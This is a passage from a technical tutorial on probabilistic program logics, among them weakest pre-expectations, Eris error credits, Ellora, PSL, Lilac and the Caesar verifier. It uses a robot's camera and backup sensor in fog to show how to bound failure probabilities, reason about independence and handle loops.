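| Average β over test inputs | none | ρβ as an average in operation; 2√(ρβ) as a per-state bound, or ρβ if the component is deterministic |
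| Any of these at confidence 1 − α | the same tools, with α reported beside the total | α/k for each of k bounds; merging adds α once |

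## Lowering the total by making the budget depend on outcomes

aHL's total of 0.102 for the robot is high mainly because the proof counts every wrong label as a failure. A lower total requires a proof that can record how dangerous each outcome is, for example that a wrong label leads to failure with probability 0.20 in fog but only 0.05 in clear weather. Expectation-based logics compute such a figure for every state, working backwards from the end of the program. Eris, the logic in which Aguirre and colleagues introduced error credits, works forwards and divides a failure budget among the outcomes of each random draw. Both can prove a total of 0.004412 for the robot, which is its exact failure probability.

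### Working backwards from failure

In this literature, an *expectation* is a function that assigns a non-negative number to every state. For failure, we use the function that is 1 in final states that violate the requirement and 0 in all others. Its average over the program's final states is the failure probability. The *weakest pre-expectation* of a program S for a function f, written wp[S](f), maps each starting state to the average value of f after S has run from that state.

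In their paper on Ellora, Barthe and colleagues name two early systems of this kind, PPDL and pGCL. Kozen published PPDL in 1983, and Morgan, McIver and Seidel developed the pGCL approach in the 1990s. Kaminski's 2019 thesis is a more recent treatment, and the developers of the verifier Caesar cite it for several of their loop rules.

Each construct of a program without loops has one rule:

```
program S                wp[S](f)

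x := e                   f with e in place of x
x := random draw         sum over v of  Pr[v] × (f with v in place of x)
S1; S2                   wp[S1]( wp[S2](f) )
if b: S1  else: S2       wp[S1](f) where b is true,
                         wp[S2](f) where b is false
```

The sequence rule contains no addition. It computes the function for S2 and then passes this whole function to S1. Since every rule is an equation and not an inequality, the result for a program without loops is exact. For the robot, the calculation runs as follows:

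```
after the program
    stopped = no                                1
    stopped = yes                               0
before the brake or backup sensor
    label right                                 0.002
    label wrong, clear                          0.05
    label wrong, fog                            0.20
before the camera
    clear    0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.05     =   0.00248
    fog      0.90 × 0.002 + 0.10 × 0.20     =   0.0218
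before the weather draw
             0.9 × 0.00248 + 0.1 × 0.0218   =   0.004412
```

The total is about 23 times lower than 0.102. Someone who doesn't know how often fog occurs can use the larger of the two weather figures, 0.0218, which holds in any weather. That figure is almost 5 times lower than 0.102 because it weights each wrong label by the backup sensor's failure probability. Knowing that only one run in ten is foggy lowers the total by roughly another factor of 5.

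The exact total also shows which failures matter:

| Way of failing | Probability |
|---|---|
| fog, wrong label, backup sensor fails | 0.002 |
| right label, brake fails | 0.001962 |
| clear, wrong label, backup sensor fails | 0.00045 |

Halving the brake's failure probability would lower the total by 0.00098, or more than a fifth. In the aHL proof, the same improvement lowers the bound only from 0.102 to 0.101, so an engineer who relied on that proof might spend all the available money on a better camera.

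### Where the union-bound logic loses precision

Pre-expectations also explain why aHL's total is so much higher. The judgment ⊢β {P} S {Q} means that wp[S], applied to the function "1 if Q is false, else 0", is at most β in every state satisfying P. A single number therefore replaces a whole function. Suppose S1 establishes R with index β1, and S2 establishes Q from R with index β2. In states that satisfy R, the probability that S2 violates Q is at most β2. In other states aHL has no information, so the only safe value is 1:

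```
wp[S2](1 if not Q, else 0)       ≤  β2 + (1 if not R, else 0)

wp[S1; S2](1 if not Q, else 0)   ≤  β2 + wp[S1](1 if not R, else 0)
                                 ≤  β2 + β1
```

This is aHL's sequence rule. With R as "the label is right", the rule puts 1 where the backward calculation has 0.05 or 0.20.

Barthe and colleagues point out that the backward calculation handles only one quantity at a time. An engineer who wants the probability of a wrong label and the probability of a crash has to run it twice. Facts that relate several probabilities, such as independence, are awkward to prove this way, which was one reason for developing Ellora.

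### Error credits

Eris treats the failure budget as something a proof owns. Owning ε *error credits* means being allowed to fail with probability up to ε. Aguirre and colleagues built Eris on Iris, a framework for separation logics. In these logics, an assertion can stand for a resource, such as a piece of memory, that a proof may not use twice. Credits follow four rules:

```
splitting     a + b credits are the same as a credits together with b credits
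discarding    a proof may throw credits away
full credit   1 credit proves anything
sampling      for a uniform draw from 0, 1, ..., N:
              ε credits before the draw become E(i) credits after outcome i,
              provided that (E(0) + E(1) + ... + E(N)) / (N + 1) = ε
```

The full-credit rule is sound because any claim about the program is true within a budget of 1, which permits failure in every run. If a full credit is available after some outcome, nothing more has to be proved about that outcome.

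The sampling rule lowers totals because whoever writes the proof chooses the function E, and only E's average has to match the budget. By an accompanying theorem, if a proof starts with ε credits and establishes that the program's result satisfies Q, then the program returns a result violating Q with probability at most ε. The probability that it crashes is also at most ε.

A credit proof for the robot begins with 0.004412 credits. At the weather draw, it assigns 0.00248 credits to clear weather and 0.0218 to fog, which is allowed because the average, weighted by probability, is still 0.004412. If there is fog, the camera draw turns 0.0218 credits into 0.002 for a right label and 0.20 for a wrong one. After a wrong label in fog, the final draw turns 0.20 credits into 1 if the backup sensor fails and 0 if it works. A run that fails this way ends with about 227 times the credits it started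 with, and the full-credit rule completes the proof for that run. The other runs that end in failure also reach a full credit. The robot stops in all remaining runs.

These are the same numbers as in the backward calculation, read in the opposite direction. But a credit proof doesn't have to be exact. If E assigns 1 to each of k unwanted outcomes and 0 to the others, the sampling rule takes k/(N + 1) from the budget to exclude those outcomes, as aHL does. Aguirre and colleagues derive this as a separate rule because tracking every outcome is often more work than the lower total is worth.

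A toy program from Aguirre and colleagues shows the difference. It draws n from 0 to 3 and returns "true" at once if n is 0 or 1. Otherwise it draws a bit k, then returns "true" if n + k is 2, returns "false" if n + k is 3, and loops forever if n + k is 4. Any result it returns must be "true". The proof has to exclude k = 1 when n = 2 and k = 0 when n = 3, so each of these cases needs 1/2 credit. The cases n = 0 and n = 1 need none. The average is (0 + 0 + 1/2 + 1/2)/4 = 1/4, which is the program's exact failure probability. The smallest bound aHL can prove is 1/2, because it has to take the larger of 0 and 1/2 for the two branches. Aguirre and colleagues also define a version of Eris that counts endless runs as failures. Its smallest possible bound here is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

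### Budgets that depend on a value in the program

Credits can also depend on a number that the program computes. In another example from Aguirre and colleagues, a program draws a length n uniformly from 0 to K, makes a list of n items and calls a function on each item. Each call fails with probability at most ε. Once n is known, the calls need nε credits, so the program needs the average of nε over all lengths, which is εK/2. In aHL the index must be a fixed number that covers the longest possible list, so the loop rule gives εK. With K = 20 and ε = 0.001, the total is 0.01 with credits and 0.02 in aHL.

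The specification of the list-processing function needs no new proof to handle credits. In ordinary separation logic, a caller can process a list if the precondition of each call holds for the corresponding item. Credits are assertions like any others, so the caller can include "and E(x) credits" in the precondition for item x. A caller with enough credits for all items can then process the whole list. E(x) can differ from item to item, so a robot working through a list of scenes could reserve more credits for foggy ones.

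### One price for operations whose risk varies

Some operations are usually safe but occasionally risky, and the caller may not know which case applies. *Amortized* accounting charges the same amount for every call and saves the surplus from safe calls for the risky ones. Programmers have long analysed running times this way, and Aguirre and colleagues apply the idea to failure probabilities.

One example is a growing array in memory where each write fails with probability ε. Adding an item normally takes one write. When the array is full, the program moves everything to a block twice the size, which requires rε credits for an array with r slots. Filling the last of 1,024 slots therefore requires 1,025ε credits, while the previous insertion required only ε. With amortization, every insertion requires 3ε. The write uses ε, and the other 2ε goes into a reserve that belongs to the array. If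 the array has just doubled from 4 slots to 8 and its reserve is empty, the next four insertions save 4 × 2ε = 8ε, exactly what the next move requires.

The total risk stays the same, since the credits still have to cover every write, but a caller can now count insertions and multiply by 3ε without knowing how full the array is.

A similar argument covers *hash functions*, which assign a short code to each piece of data. Many programs rely on different data getting different codes. If the codes are random, there are M of them and s are already in use, the next new item gets a used code with probability s/M. Over q items these probabilities add up to

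(0 + 1 + ... + (q − 1)) / M = q(q − 1) / (2M),

or (q − 1)/(2M) per item on average. With a million codes and 100 items, the total is 0.00495. Charging every item the highest price, 99/M, would give 0.0099. Charging the average price gives the correct total, because the first half of the items pay more than they need and the surplus covers the second half. This matters when several parts of a program share one hash function, as none of them can easily know how many codes the others have used.

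Aguirre and colleagues then use this hash function in a *Merkle tree*, a tree of hash codes that lets a client check that stored data are unaltered. The check computes one code per level, so the probability that it accepts an invalid proof is at most the tree's height times the error budget per item. The budget per item doesn't depend on what else the program has hashed, provided the total number of items stays within the agreed limit q.

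They also remove the limit on the number of items by doubling the number of codes whenever the table reaches a threshold. If the table starts with V codes and a threshold of R items, each insertion adds 3R/(4V) to the bound on the failure probability, however many insertions came before. The bound keeps growing, so it can't guarantee that an endless sequence is safe. With V = 1,024R, each insertion adds about 0.00073, and after 1,366 insertions the bound exceeds 1 and carries no information.

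### What the lower total demands

A proof that averages over the outcomes of a draw needs the probability of each outcome and a failure bound for the rest of the program after it. For the robot, this means six figures: the probability of fog, two error rates for the camera, one for the brake and two for the backup sensor. The aHL proof needs neither the probability of fog nor any figure for the backup sensor. If the figures are estimated from data, each takes a share of the allowed error α, so more figures require more tests.

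The backup sensor's figure of 0.20 has to hold in the foggy runs in which the camera has already made a mistake. Suppose one foggy run in ten has dense fog, in which both devices always fail, and in light fog the camera never errs. The camera's error rate in fog is then still 0.10. If the backup sensor fails in about 11% of runs in light fog, its overall rate in fog is still 0.20. But now every wrong label in fog means dense fog, so the backup sensor fails every time. The figure for fog rises from 0.0218 to

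0.90 × 0.002 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.1018,

and the robot's failure probability rises to 0.012412, nearly three times the calculated total. The rules of the logic are not at fault. The program text claims that 0.20 applies after any label in fog, and for this robot that claim is false. The total of 0.102 remains valid, since it never relied on the backup sensor.

Measured figures are often only upper bounds, and for the probabilities of outcomes an upper bound isn't always the cautious choice. Imagine a backup sensor that fails with probability 0.001 in clear weather, which makes it more reliable than the brake. If the camera mislabels at most 1% of clear scenes, putting 0.01 into the calculation gives

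0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00199.

A camera that never makes mistakes would give 0.002. Overstating the camera's error rate has made the robot look slightly safer than it might be. A safe calculation uses whichever permitted probabilities give the highest average. Replacing 0.99 with 1 is simpler and also safe. Failure bounds for the rest of the program don't cause this problem, because raising one of them can never lower the total.

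### Can Eris prove every true bound?

No aHL proof can get the robot's total below 0.10, so aHL is *incomplete*, meaning that some true bounds have no proof in it. Hostert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Completeness of Iris-Based Program Logics* that Eris can prove every true failure bound for programs that don't allocate new memory. They checked the result with the Rocq proof assistant, both for standard Eris and for the version that counts endless runs as failures.

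For the version that counts endless runs, the proof first considers runs of at most n steps. It gives each state credits equal to the probability that a run from there doesn't succeed within the remaining steps. Before a random draw, this probability is the average of the corresponding probabilities after the draw, as the sampling rule requires. If a run uses up its steps without success, the proof has a full credit and is finished.

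If a program has no fixed limit on its number of steps, the probability that it has not succeeded within n steps may approach ε without reaching it. The argument above then requires slightly more than ε credits. A later version of Eris, for concurrent programs, added a rule that removes this excess. Under this rule, a claim that is provable with every budget greater than ε is also provable with ε. A similar rule would let the algebra aGKAT prove the exact bound of 1/2 for its three-sided die.

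The exception for memory comes from the proof rule for allocation, not from probability. In Eris's programming language, the address of newly allocated memory is predictable, but the rule lets a proof assume only that the address is new. A bound that depends on the specific address may therefore be true but not provable.

The theorem also doesn't extend to programs that call unknown code. Li, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) note in *Elton* that Puming Liu's earlier completeness proof covers only *closed* programs, which have no unknown parts. They extend Eris to handle some cases where the standard rules seem to fail.

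Completeness doesn't make proofs easy to find, either. The theorem's proof assigns each state its exact failure probability, which is what an engineer is trying to work out.

### Automation

For a program without loops, a computer can carry out the backward calculation unaided. Ellora's implementation includes a procedure of this kind, and *Caesar* describes a verifier built around the method. In its input language, the robot would look roughly like this:

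```
coproc robot() -> (failed: Bool)
  pre 0.004412
  post ite(failed, 1, 0)              // 1 if failed, else 0
{
  var fog: Bool = flip(0.1)
  var wrong: Bool
  if fog { wrong = flip(0.10) } else { wrong = flip(0.01) }
  if wrong {
    if fog { failed = flip(0.20) } else { failed = flip(0.05) }
  } else {
    failed = flip(0.002)
  }
}
```

The keyword `coproc` specifies an upper bound, meaning that the average of the `post` value after the program must be at most the `pre` value before it. Caesar computes the pre-expectation as a formula and passes the comparison to Z3, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetical formulas hold. If 0.004 replaced 0.004412, the check should fail. Caesar tries to trace such failures back to particular lines of the program. Each branch may double the number of cases, which can make the formulas very large, so Caesar removes unreachable cases as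 it goes.

For a loop, the user typically supplies an *invariant*, here a function that bounds the failure probability from every state at the start of a round, and Caesar checks that it is a bound. If the check fails, the desired total may still be true, because the invariant may be too weak. To show that a total is false, the user has to choose a different rule, such as one that unrolls the loop a fixed number of times. Caesar warns about combinations of rules that would make a proof or a refutation invalid.

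The main example in *Caesar* is a protocol that sends a series of packets over an unreliable channel and gives up if one packet is lost too many times in a row. Each attempt fails with probability 0.01. With t attempts per packet and n packets, the bound is

1 − (1 − 0.01^t)^n.

For t = 2 and n = 100, this is about 0.01, whereas adding up the failure probabilities of all 200 possible attempts gives 2. The bound has t and n as variables, so one proof covers all their values, while a model checker normally needs particular numbers. Caesar can also translate some programs for the model checker Storm, which calculates the value without an invariant if the number of states is finite.

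Checking a finished annotation tends to be fast. *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2023), an earlier paper on Caesar, reports an average of 0.2 seconds and a maximum of 2.3 seconds on benchmarks with unbounded loops or recursion. These times don't include finding the invariants. Separate tools search for them, and as of May 2026 Caesar's developers planned to build such methods into the verifier, including searches by large language models. For programs and bounds that use only linear arithmetic, the check is decidable with several of Caesar's loop rules. An algorithm can then always determine whether a proposed invariant works, though no verifier can do this for all probabilistic programs.

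## Multiplying probabilities for redundant components

Designers often add a backup so that a system fails only if two devices both fail. The union bound is of little use for such a pair because it bounds the probability that at least one device fails. The robot's camera mislabels 0.019 of scenes on average, and its backup sensor, if it ran every time, would fail in 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.065 of them. The union bound adds these to get 0.084, but a wrong label leads to a crash only if the backup fails too. The probability that both fail is 0.00245, about twice the 0.001235 obtained by multiplying the two failure rates.

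### Bounds that need no independence

The event "both fail" is a part of "the camera fails" and also a part of "the backup fails", so

Pr[A and B] ≤ the smaller of Pr[A] and Pr[B].

For the robot, this gives 0.019. The bound is tight, because if the only thing that ever goes wrong is mud covering both lenses at once, the two devices always fail together and the backup doesn't help. For any number of devices, without further knowledge, we can only guarantee that a redundant system is at least as reliable as its most reliable part.

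One product is always correct, by the definition of conditional probability:

Pr[A and B] = Pr[A] × Pr[B | A].

After a wrong label, the robot's backup fails with probability 0.00245 / 0.019, or about 0.129, because more than half of all wrong labels occur in fog. Multiplying by 0.065 assumes that a wrong label leaves the backup's failure probability unchanged.

A per-state guarantee makes this assumption unnecessary. If the backup fails with probability at most 0.20 in every state, including states in which the camera has just made a mistake, then Pr[B | A] is at most 0.20 and both devices fail with probability at most 0.019 × 0.20 = 0.0038. Only the device that runs second needs this guarantee; for the camera, a bound on its average failure probability over the scenes it actually encounters is enough.

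### How a shared cause raises the joint probability

Fog harms both devices. Multiplying within each kind of weather and then averaging gives the right answer:

0.9 × (0.01 × 0.05) + 0.1 × (0.10 × 0.20) = 0.00245.

A little algebra gives the size of the error in the simple product. Let q be the probability of fog, a0 and a1 the camera's failure probabilities in clear weather and in fog, and b0 and b1 the same for the backup. Then

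Pr[both fail] = (product of the averages) + q(1 − q)(a1 − a0)(b1 − b0).

For the robot, the extra term is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.09 × 0.15 = 0.001215, almost as large as the product itself. Leaving it out lowers the robot's calculated total failure probability from 0.004412 to about 0.0032.

The extra term is negative if fog harms one device and helps the other. For example, a different backup might fail with probability 0.07 in clear weather and 0.02 in fog. Its average failure probability is still 0.065, so comparing averages wouldn't distinguish it from the first backup. But the probability that both devices fail is only 0.00083, a third of the original figure.

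Shared causes of failure matter most when the individual devices are reliable. Suppose three sensors each fail in one run out of 100, so the product of their failure probabilities is one in a million. If a power cut disables all three in one run out of 10,000, the probability that they all fail is at least 100 times that product, and adding more sensors to the same power supply can't bring it below one in 10,000.

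Multiplying within each kind of weather requires *conditional independence*, which means that once we fix the weather, a wrong label does not change the probability that the backup fails. The earlier example of dense fog, in which both devices always fail, violates this condition because "fog" still covers two different situations. If we don't assume conditional independence, we can use only the smaller figure in each kind of weather, 0.01 and 0.10, and their average is 0.019 again, so splitting runs by weather gains nothing.

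| What we assume about the two devices | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| nothing beyond their failure rates | at most 0.019 |
| the backup fails with probability at most 0.20 in every state | at most 0.0038 |
| independence within each kind of weather | 0.00245 |
| independence over all runs (false for this robot) | 0.001235 |

### Stating independence in a proof

Ellora can express independence, which aHL and error credits cannot. Barthe and colleagues write #{x, y} for the claim that the variables x and y are independent. For a program that always halts, this means that the probability of x = v and y = w both holding is the product of their separate probabilities, for all values v and w. The same product rule applies to every combination of values in a larger set of variables.

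Checking every combination of values is tedious, so Ellora includes a smaller logic with convenient rules for independence. Its rule for random draws adds a newly drawn variable to a set of independent ones. Its rule for `if` applies only when the condition isn't random, because random branching can break independence. Suppose a program with the same structure as the robot's tosses a coin b, then draws x1 and x2 with probabilities that depend on b. The two variables are independent within each branch, but generally not after the branches merge. Ellora can still prove 0.00245 by calculating it directly, but the independence rules don't help.

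Multiplying the failure probabilities of three or more devices requires a proof that the failures are *mutually* independent, meaning independent as a whole set and not just in pairs. Barthe and colleagues verify a program that turns a few random bits into many more, any two of which are independent. Its simplest case has two fair bits, a and b, and a third that is 0 exactly when a = b. If each bit represents a device and 0 means failure, each device fails half the time and any two fail independently, but all three fail together with probability 1/4 rather than 1/8.

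### Independence as separation

In ordinary separation logic, P * Q means that memory splits into two parts that don't overlap, one satisfying P and the other Q. *A Probabilistic Separation Logic* (Barthe, Hsu and Liao, 2019) introduced a logic, PSL, in which P * Q instead means that the random variables split into two groups that are independent of each other, one satisfying P and the other Q.

The benefit is a version of the frame rule that also carries independence through a program step:

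```
    {P} S {Q}
-------------------
{P * R} S {Q * R}

provided that
  1. S changes no variable that R mentions
  2. Q mentions only variables that P mentions
     or that S always sets before reading
  3. P covers every variable that S reads before setting
```

Here R can be a fact about the camera and S the code for the backup. P covers every variable S reads, and P * R makes those variables independent of the camera. Whatever S computes from them and from new random draws is therefore also independent of the camera. If S is just a random draw, P can be "true", and the rule shows that the new value is independent of everything before it.

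For the robot, the third condition correctly blocks the proof. The backup's code reads the weather, so P has to cover the weather. But then P * R holds only if the weather is independent of the camera's label, and it isn't.

Two variables can also be independent even though one was computed from the other. PSL's introductory example is the one-time pad, which encrypts a message m by combining it bit by bit with a random key k. The proof has three steps:

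```
m has some distribution                              before the program
m has some distribution  *  k is uniform             after drawing k
m has some distribution  *  ciphertext is uniform    after combining m and k
```

The last step uses an axiom about exclusive-or. An eavesdropper who sees the ciphertext learns nothing about m. *Formal Verification of Probing Security via Conditional Independence* (2026) treats masking, a way of protecting secrets inside cryptographic hardware, as a generalisation of this example and therefore a natural use for such logics.

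### When independence survives a program step

PSL's three side conditions are awkward, and the logic excludes some programs, such as those with a loop whose condition is random. Jereb and Simpson (2025), in *Safety, Relative Tightness and the Probabilistic Frame Rule*, show that only the first condition is necessary if triples have a slightly stronger meaning, in which {P} S {Q} also guarantees that S never reads a variable to which P gives no value.

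The one-line program `backup := camera`, which copies the camera's verdict, shows why this guarantee matters. Without it, the triple {true} `backup := camera` {backup has a value} is valid. Adding "the camera's verdict is random" to the precondition and postcondition would then lead to the false conclusion that the backup is independent of the camera it just copied. With the guarantee, the original triple is already invalid, because "true" doesn't ensure that `camera` has a value.

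Jereb and Simpson use the guarantee to derive a property they call relative tightness, which requires P to describe everything in the random state that affects the results of S that Q mentions. So independence from R still holds after a step if the step doesn't change R's variables and P, which is independent of R, covers everything the step uses. They prove the frame rule for a language with unrestricted loops and random branching, but leave a full set of proof rules to future work.

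### Conditioning on the shared cause

The robot's two devices are independent only once the weather is fixed, so a proof must condition on the weather. *Lilac* (Li, Ahmed and Holtzen, 2023) adds an operator for "given the value of x" to a separation logic. Any assertion can appear under this operator, including P * Q, which then means conditional independence given x.

In Lilac's small programming language, each coin toss has a fixed probability. To model the robot, we can toss a coin for each device in each kind of weather and let the weather decide which coins count. Let 1 stand for failure:

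```
fog := 1 with probability 0.1, else 0
c0  := 1 with probability 0.01, else 0      # camera, clear
c1  := 1 with probability 0.10, else 0      # camera, fog
b0  := 1 with probability 0.05, else 0      # backup, clear
b1  := 1 with probability 0.20, else 0      # backup, fog
camera := c1 if fog = 1, else c0
backup := b1 if fog = 1, else b0
```

The product camera × backup is 1 when both devices fail and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability that both fail. Writing E[x] for the average of x, the derivation needs three of Lilac's rules:

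```
1. The five draws are independent:   fog * c0 * c1 * b0 * b1

2. Whatever is independent of fog keeps its distribution
   when we fix the value of fog:
       given fog:   c0 * c1 * b0 * b1

3. If x and y are independent, E[x × y] = E[x] × E[y]:
       given fog = 0:   E[camera × backup] = 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005
       given fog = 1:   E[camera × backup] = 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

4. The overall average is the average of the conditional averages:
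       E[camera × backup] = 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.00245
```

The third step multiplies probabilities, and the proof must establish x * y before it can use that rule. A proof in Lilac can't multiply 0.019 by 0.065, because the robot's `camera` and `backup` satisfy `camera * backup` only in the "given fog" part.

Conditioning can also destroy independence. PSL's paper gives the example of two fair coins x and y, where z is true if at least one of them is true. The coins are independent, but among runs in which z is true, if one coin is false, the other must be true. The same thing happens when engineers record only the runs in which something went wrong. If two devices fail independently with probability 0.1 each, each fails in 53% of the recorded runs, but both fail in only 5%, not the 28% that multiplication would give. In these records, each device therefore seems less likely to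 fail when the other does. In *Bayesian Separation Logic*, Ho, Wu and Raad (2025) extend Lilac's approach to programs that discard runs that don't match an observation, and prove correlations of this kind.

### Comparing designs, and programs that allocate memory

Sometimes a designer wants to know only that one design is at least as good as another. *Bluebell* (Bao, D'Osualdo and Farzan, 2024) combines independence and conditioning with relational reasoning, which follows two programs side by side and matches their random draws. Its opening example compares two programs that test whether a number x lies between the smallest and largest elements of a set. The first program draws N elements to look for one that is at least x, then draws N more to look for one that is at most x. The second draws 2N elements and uses each for both checks.

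In the first version the checks are independent, so their success probabilities multiply. In the second they share data, which lowers the failure probability here because each check gets twice as many samples. If a tenth of draws are larger than x, the rest are smaller, and N = 10, the first version misses the right answer with probability 0.349 and the second with probability 0.122. Without calculating either figure, Bluebell can prove that the second version is never worse, by pairing each draw of one program with a draw of the other and showing that the second program succeeds whenever the first does.

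Until recently, none of these logics could handle programs that allocate memory as they run. *First Steps Towards Probabilistic Iris* (Lohse, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to how earlier logics define P * Q, which requires memory locations to be divided into the same two groups in every run. In one example, a program tosses a coin to decide whether to allocate an extra cell, then stores two independent coin tosses in two new cells. The same address may hold either result depending on the first toss, so no fixed division works. The paper's logic, Amaryllis, requires the cells to be different only within each run.

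Amaryllis also has a rule for proving a step separately under each condition and then combining the results. For example, a user can verify the backup's code once for clear weather and once for fog, then combine the two proofs to cover random weather. PSL has no such rule, and Bluebell's version has a restriction that prevents later use of the frame rule. Lohse and colleagues checked all their results in the Rocq proof assistant. So far, Amaryllis covers only programs that halt and draw from finitely many values, and it doesn't support concurrency.

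### Where independence comes from

A proof can derive independence from the program only if the program's random draws are independent. Ho, Wu and Raad (2026), in *Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs*, prove that a standard algorithm for turning two uniform random numbers into two normally distributed ones produces independent outputs if its inputs are independent. The outputs are not independent if a caller passes the same number twice. Software usually gets its numbers from a pseudorandom generator, whose outputs are not independent in the strict sense. Dal Lago, Davoli and Kapron (2024), in *On Separation Logic, Computational Independence, and Pseudorandomness*, adapt separation logic to a weaker notion of independence, under which no efficient algorithm can detect the dependence except with negligible probability.

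For cameras and backup sensors, the draws in the program are assumptions about the physical world. The Lilac derivation proves that 0.00245 follows from the robot program, but not that fog affects the real devices as the program describes. A safety case has to state that link as an assumption, such as "Given clear weather or fog, a wrong label does not raise the probability that the backup fails." This inequality is enough for an upper bound. Engineers can support it with evidence about the devices, such as different physical principles, separate power supplies and separately developed software. They can also look for shared causes of failure that "clear" and "fog" leave out, such as mud or low sun.

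When failure probabilities are small, tests rarely show whether two devices fail independently. Suppose each device fails with probability 0.001, a figure that about 3,000 failure-free tests of each can support at 95% confidence. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.000001. If a shared cause makes that probability 0.0001, a hundred times higher, a team that tests both devices together 3,000 times still has a 74% chance of never seeing them fail together. Seeing no joint failures would support a joint failure probability of at most 0.001, which the team could already conclude from either device alone.

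Supporting a joint failure probability of 0.000001 directly by testing would take about 3 million joint tests without a joint failure. A team that could run that many wouldn't need to assume independence, because those results would already bound the joint failure probability.

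## Bounding failure over loops and long runs

aHL's loop rule turns a failure bound of β per round into kβ for at most k rounds, which works only for short loops. With the robot's aHL figure of 0.102 per trip, the bound passes 1 on the tenth trip. Even with the exact figure of 0.004412, it passes 1 after 226 trips. If nobody knows in advance how many rounds there will be, as with a controller that runs until someone switches it off, the rule gives no bound at all.

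The rule is only part of the problem. A robot that fails on each trip with probability 0.004412, whatever happened before, is certain to fail eventually. Proving a small total failure probability over an unlimited run therefore requires some further fact about the loop, for example that later rounds are safer, that the loop usually stops early, or that errors in different rounds tend to cancel.

### A hundred trips

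Suppose the robot makes 100 trips and meets one obstacle on each. Failure now means that the robot fails to stop for at least one obstacle. The total failure probability depends on how the weather carries over from trip to trip.

| Weather | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| no assumption about how it carries over | 100 × 0.004412 | 0.441 |
| a new draw for each trip | 1 − (1 − 0.004412)^100 | 0.357 |
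| one draw that lasts for all trips | 0.9 × 0.220 + 0.1 × 0.890 | 0.287 |

In the last row, 0.220 is the probability of at least one failure in 100 trips in clear weather, 1 − (1 − 0.00248)^100, and 0.890 is the corresponding probability in fog, 1 − (1 − 0.0218)^100.

The average number of failures in 100 trips is 0.441 in every case. A series with three failures counts three times toward that average but is only one failed series. With new weather for each trip, a series that has any failures has about 1.24 on average (0.441 / 0.357). With lasting weather it has about 1.54, because half of all failures fall in the foggy tenth of the series. The same average number of failures is then spread over fewer series, so the probability that a series fails is lower. For a series that starts in lasting fog, however, that probability is 0.890.

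Dependence between trips can also raise the total failure probability above the figure for independent trips. Suppose a warehouse has 200 loading bays, one of which has a glass wall that the robot always hits, and the robot visits 100 different bays chosen at random. Each trip fails with probability 1/200, or 0.005, and at most one trip can fail, so the total is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. The formula for independent trips gives 0.394.

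Xie's rule gives the same formula without assuming independence, but it needs a per-state guarantee. The robot has such a guarantee when the weather is new for each trip, but not in the warehouse, where every safe visit makes the glass wall more likely to come next. After 99 safe trips, the next trip fails with probability 1/101.

### Budgets that shrink from round to round

Infinitely many budgets can have a finite sum. Suppose round i gets β/(i(i + 1)). This equals β/i − β/(i + 1), so in the sum

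β/2 + β/6 + β/12 + ...

everything cancels except the initial β. The total failure probability is then at most β, however long the loop runs.

Round 1,000 may fail with probability at most β/1,001,000, and not every system can meet a limit this small. Report-noisy-max can meet it by accepting a larger error. With ε = 1 and β = 0.05, the noise bound rises from 4.4 in round 1 to 17.5 in round 1,000 and 31.3 in round 1,000,000, so accuracy falls slowly. The robot's camera can't meet the limit because its error rates are fixed.

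### An invariant that carries the remaining budget

aHL's loop rule allows only one index for all rounds, so it can't express a shrinking budget. Eris can, because error credits may appear in the condition that each round preserves. For the budgets above, this invariant is "β/i credits remain before round i". Round i spends β/(i(i + 1)) and leaves β/(i + 1), which is what the next round needs. One check therefore covers every round. Since endless runs don't count as failures in ordinary Eris, the program has to stop as soon as it violates the requirement. Otherwise a controller that fails and then carries on forever would satisfy the bound.

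The remaining budget may also depend on what the program has drawn. In the example from the section on aHL, the program rerolls a three-sided die whenever it shows 0, and fails if it ends on 1. A proof can start with 1/2 credit and assign 1/2 credit to a 0, a full credit to a 1, and none to a 2. The average is (1/2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/2, as the sampling rule requires. After a 0, the proof again has 1/2 credit, so "1/2 credit before each roll" is an invariant. It gives the exact failure probability, 1/2, which aGKAT can only approach.

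### Loops that retry until they succeed

Many programs draw a value, check it and try again if it is unsuitable. For example, a program can simulate a six-sided die by using three random bits to draw a number from 0 to 7, repeating until it gets one from 0 to 5. The result is always correct if the program finishes, but termination still needs a proof.

The version of Eris that counts endless runs as failures can show this. Ordinary Eris lets a proof assume that a program's calls to itself already meet their specification. That assumption would be unsound here, because a program that did nothing but call itself would then satisfy any specification. Aguirre and colleagues replace it with *induction by error amplification*. The proof starts with any positive number of credits ε and gives all of them to the unsuccessful outcomes:

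```
0 to 5    probability 6/8    accept       0 credits
6 or 7    probability 2/8    try again    4ε credits

average   6/8 × 0 + 2/8 × 4ε = ε
```

Every rejection multiplies the credits by 4. A proof that starts with a millionth of a credit has more than a full credit after ten rejections, and the full-credit rule then completes the proof. The same argument works for any positive starting amount ε, so the probability of never finishing is below every positive number and is therefore 0. For a program that draws from 0 to M and accepts values up to N, the factor is (M + 1)/(M − N).

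In general, a proof may assume that the next call meets its specification if it can supply k times the current credits, for some fixed k greater than 1. The factor has to be fixed because credits that grow by a smaller factor each round may never reach 1. For example, if a loop stops in round i with probability 1/(i + 1)², all the growth factors together only double the credits. A proof that starts with less than 1/2 credit therefore never reaches a full credit, and the loop runs forever with probability 1/2.

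The same argument bounds long runs. The die program needs more than n tries with probability (2/8)^n, which is below one in a million for n = 10. Aguirre and colleagues prove this in Eris by adding a counter and making the program give up after n tries, because the logic has no direct way to express running time. Real controllers often need such a limit anyway. For example, a controller that rereads a sensor until the value looks plausible still has to brake before it reaches the obstacle.

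### Loops whose errors partly cancel

In some loops no single round is a failure, and only an unlucky majority of rounds does harm. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs*, use a race as their opening example:

```
tortoise := 40;  hare := 0
while tortoise ≤ 99 and hare ≤ 99:
    tortoise := tortoise + 1
    hare := hare + 2 with probability 0.5, else unchanged

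# requirement: tortoise ≥ 100
```

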